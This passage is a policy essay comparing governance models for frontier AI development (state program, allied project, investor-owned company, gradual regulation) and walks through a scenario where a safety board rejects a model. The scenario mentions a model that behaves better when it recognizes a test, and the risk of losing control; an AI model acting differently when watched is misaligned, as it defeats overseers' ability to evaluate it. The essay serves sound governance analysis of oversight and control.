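The best argument for a single state program is that it would have no domestic rival. It could adopt a single set of what Hastings-Woodhouse calls "pause thresholds" without worrying that a less careful American developer would overtake it. The labs' own stopping rules are weakest when a rival is close behind. Suppose the leading American lab is a month ahead of the next one and a year ahead of China. If it pauses for three months, it loses its lead at home. A program that combined all the American labs could pause for three months and still be nine months ahead of China.

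A single program would also give an unsafe system fewer chances to be wrongly approved. Suppose five labs each have a 20 percent chance of misjudging such a system as safe. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one lab goes ahead is 67 percent. For one equally careful program, the chance is 20 percent. The state also doesn't need to sell a product to pay its staff, and its voters would suffer some of the harm from an accident.

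But a state program might be less careful than a lab. The same government would pay for the program, run it and appoint its judges, and secrecy would keep most of the evidence from everyone else. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an analysis by the research organization Forethought, points out that merging the labs would leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and motivation to expose malpractice. If the government had merged the labs to beat China, a pause might also be politically harder, even with a longer lead. China might respond by merging its own labs and speeding up. In the example, the single program becomes more dangerous than the five labs if its chance of wrongly approving an unsafe system rises above 67 percent, and that chance is 100 percent for a board that approves everything.

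Forethought also argues that competition can improve safety, because companies inspect each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Its best guess is that centralizing would be harmful overall, mainly because it would concentrate power, but it stresses that this is very uncertain. It warns that a single project could more easily abandon its checks and balances, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival."

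The record so far favors skeptics who doubt that the government would stop its own AGI program. The Pentagon has rarely ended its own programs, even though the Nunn-McCurdy law presumes termination when costs overrun severely, while the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its best models in June 2026. A single government program would probably be better than companies at rejecting models only if it had a long lead over its rivals and reviewers its leaders couldn't control. Removing domestic rivals would achieve little if officials then treated the race with China as a reason to approve every model.

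The government could instead support several projects and drop any that failed, as NASA did with Rocketplane Kistler. Forethought suggests combining several projects with a central body that must approve the training of any much more capable model. It also describes a smaller central project that would only pre-train and test models. Private companies would then adapt models close to the frontier and compete to sell access to them, which would give outsiders a chance to find faults.

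### Sharing control with allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and leading AI and chip companies. The allies would share the cost and contribute chips, researchers and energy. They would expect information about what they were paying for, so a reckless decision would be harder to make in secret. Belfield says secrecy contributed to Cold War panics such as the "missile gap," an imagined Soviet lead that encouraged an arms race.

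Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on five of them, including safety, but last on feasibility. These rankings are judgments, and Belfield presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

The allies might not be able to stop much. Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions after informing or consulting them, although they could withdraw. Withdrawing would put real pressure on Washington if the program needed its next chips from Taiwan or chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, but it would have little effect on a model the program had already trained. Belfield's closest comparison is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allied money and became notorious for delays and overruns, so adding funders doesn't necessarily harden a budget constraint.

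Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would give the allies more power. It is modeled on Intelsat, an international satellite organization. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, but major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the nine founding members. Any four founders could therefore block deployment. Starting a training run is not on the draft treaty's list of major decisions, so the United States could probably approve a run alone if it complied with the project's agreed safety policy.

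The proposal also gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the project's data centers. This would let an ally stop the program without American consent, which none of the voting rules allows. The author admits that the United States might not accept this and mentions an alternative in which each country could destroy only its own share of the chips. An ally with 10 percent of the chips could then slow the program but not stop it.

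### Investors as owners

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. Bostrom prefers established property law to untested institutions, and thinks the plan is realistic because it is close to the current situation. A national project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population from ownership. Rival countries that held shares in the company might have less reason to race against or sabotage it, though Bostrom doesn't expect shareholdings at today's level to make them give up their own programs.

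The company's home government would promise not to nationalize it, but could still block unsafe products or halt development until the company met safety standards. The government would therefore be judging someone else's work instead of its own.

Parts of the plan could weaken that power, however. In the single-company version, the government might subsidize the company and hold back its competitors, leaving no good replacement if it refused the company's model. Shareholders around the world, including foreign governments, would lose money if the government stopped the company. Bostrom expects that an AGI company might fend off a shutdown by raising the threat of Chinese competition. He also thinks ordinary regulation could be too slow, and suggests putting officials inside the company or forming a public-private partnership. The more officials helped run the company, though, the more they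 would be judging their own work. A refusal would be easier with several companies.

### Gradual government control

The government could also tighten its control of private labs step by step. Belfield describes how this might begin. Labs would first have to notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually get approval before training or releasing a model. The government would bar companies that refused from assembling enough advanced chips for a large run. If these rules weren't enough, it could place inspectors in the labs, appoint directors to their boards, and finally run parts of the labs' work itself.

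This approach avoids buying or seizing companies worth trillions of dollars, and officials could stop once they had enough control. They could refuse even a lab with plenty of money by withholding chips. But the government might gradually become a developer without deciding to. It could begin as a regulator, become the labs' largest customer, buy shares in them and then start choosing their projects. Each step would give it another reason to approve the next model. Congress could reduce this risk by keeping the agency that approves models separate from any agency that funds labs, owns their shares or buys their products.

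| | State program with a safety board | Allied partnership | Investor-owned company | Private labs that need approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the next payment | Congress | Mainly the U.S. and its partners | Investors and customers | Investors and customers |
| What happens if reviewers do nothing | Stops at each checkpoint | Depends on the agreement | Probably continues | Stops before large runs or releases |
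| Who can remove the reviewers | The president | Probably the U.S. government | The host government | The president |
| Who outside can see the evidence | Few people, if the program is secret | Allies, in part | Regulators and perhaps investors | Regulators and independent testers |
| What leaders lose by stopping | Their lead and their reputations | Their lead and perhaps their partners | Sales and share value | Sales and their place in the market |

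The program's leaders would have a lot to lose by stopping it, but scheduling a pause in advance could make stopping less embarrassing. Forethought has proposed an international convention under which the United States would pause frontier development for one month when AI reached set levels of capability. A director who stopped on schedule would not have to admit a failure. But a month might not be enough to repair a serious fault, so the program would still need a way to refuse to resume development.

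### A safety case that fails

Suppose a state program adopts the Hastings-Woodhouse design with a five-member board, and four members must approve a model. The program has trained a new model and wants to use it to speed up its own research. Before training, the board set the highest acceptable chance of losing control of the model at 1 in 1,000. The risk team now puts that chance at 1 in 50, because the audit team has found that the model behaves better when it recognizes a test. The board votes three to two in favor, one vote short, so the safety case fails at the checkpoint before internal deployment. Engineers think they can fix the fault in four months. The same week, intelligence officials report that a rival country is six months behind.

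If these estimates are right, the program can make the repair and still be two months ahead. People who want to proceed without the repair might therefore claim that the rival is closer than the report says. The separate intelligence office would make this harder, especially if a second agency checked its estimate. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the panic in January 2025 over a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although later analysis suggested that its performance could have been predicted from existing trends. Even if the rival were closer, the chance of losing control of the American model would be the same.

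Managers might accept the estimate of 1 in 50 and ask the board to raise its limit. This would be like revising a program's cost baseline after an overrun. The law could prevent it by fixing the limit before training and applying any change only to later models.

There could still be a serious argument for taking the risk. Suppose waiting would raise the rival's chance of winning from 10 to 20 percent and cut the chance of losing control from 2 percent to 0.1 percent. Waiting is then better if losing control is more than about five times as bad as losing the race. Experts in AI testing have no special authority to compare those harms. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible, so to go ahead, elected officials would have to accept the extra risk openly, without changing the technical limit.

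The program could also describe the same use as "extended testing." Or it could ask permission for the model to summarize papers, then to write code, and later to run experiments. The design allows the board to approve internal use for some purposes and not others, so each request might look modest. To prevent this, the law could define deployment by what the model can access and how much computing power it uses. Every increase beyond a set limit would then need a new vote.

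The technical team could keep resubmitting a rejected model without fixing it. If the board had a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model each time, the model would have a 41 percent chance of passing within five attempts. Each new submission should require evidence that engineers have fixed the fault. The audit team would also need tests that the developers had never seen.

The government might instead give the model to another agency or a contractor that the board doesn't oversee, much as the Missile Defense Agency escaped the Pentagon's usual buying rules. Congress could write the safety law to cover every copy of the model, whoever has it.

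The president could also dismiss the two members who voted no. The three who remained would still be one vote short, so the Senate would have to confirm at least one new member who would approve the model. The law would need to bar temporary appointments made without Senate confirmation. A friendly Senate might act within weeks, but a divided one could easily take longer than the four-month repair.

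A president who didn't want to wait could order the staff to use the model anyway. One technical obstacle would be chips that don't start a large job until several parties approve it with cryptographic keys. Belfield discusses such chips as a way to control training runs. If they could also control the use of finished models, the board could hold one of the keys. But the program's engineers would control the building and might eventually find a way to bypass the approval requirement. Developing the chips would also take time, so the government would have to begin well before it needed them.

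Congress could also bar the program from spending money to deploy a model until the board approved it. Officials who spent the money anyway would risk breaking the Antideficiency Act. Congress could fund repairs and salaries separately, so the director would not have to deploy the model to keep the program running.

Employees might still receive a secret order to go ahead. Contractors already have legal protection when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but such a danger could be hard to prove for an AI system that had not yet caused harm. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect people who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The law would also have to specify who in Congress they could safely give classified evidence to.

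If the repair took eight months instead of four, the rival would probably catch up. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that, if a long pause looked likely, the United States tell China it had stopped, ideally show evidence of the danger, and try to negotiate a treaty. China might not believe the evidence, or might use the time to get ahead, so she proposes a separate project to develop ways of checking that countries keep such agreements. That project would have to start years before the failed safety case to be ready in time.

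Congress could still pass a law exempting the model, as it did for the Tellico Dam. No design can prevent that, and in a democracy elected officials should probably have the final say. But Congress can make the decision harder to hide by requiring the board to announce every refusal publicly, without revealing technical secrets, before either chamber votes on an exemption.
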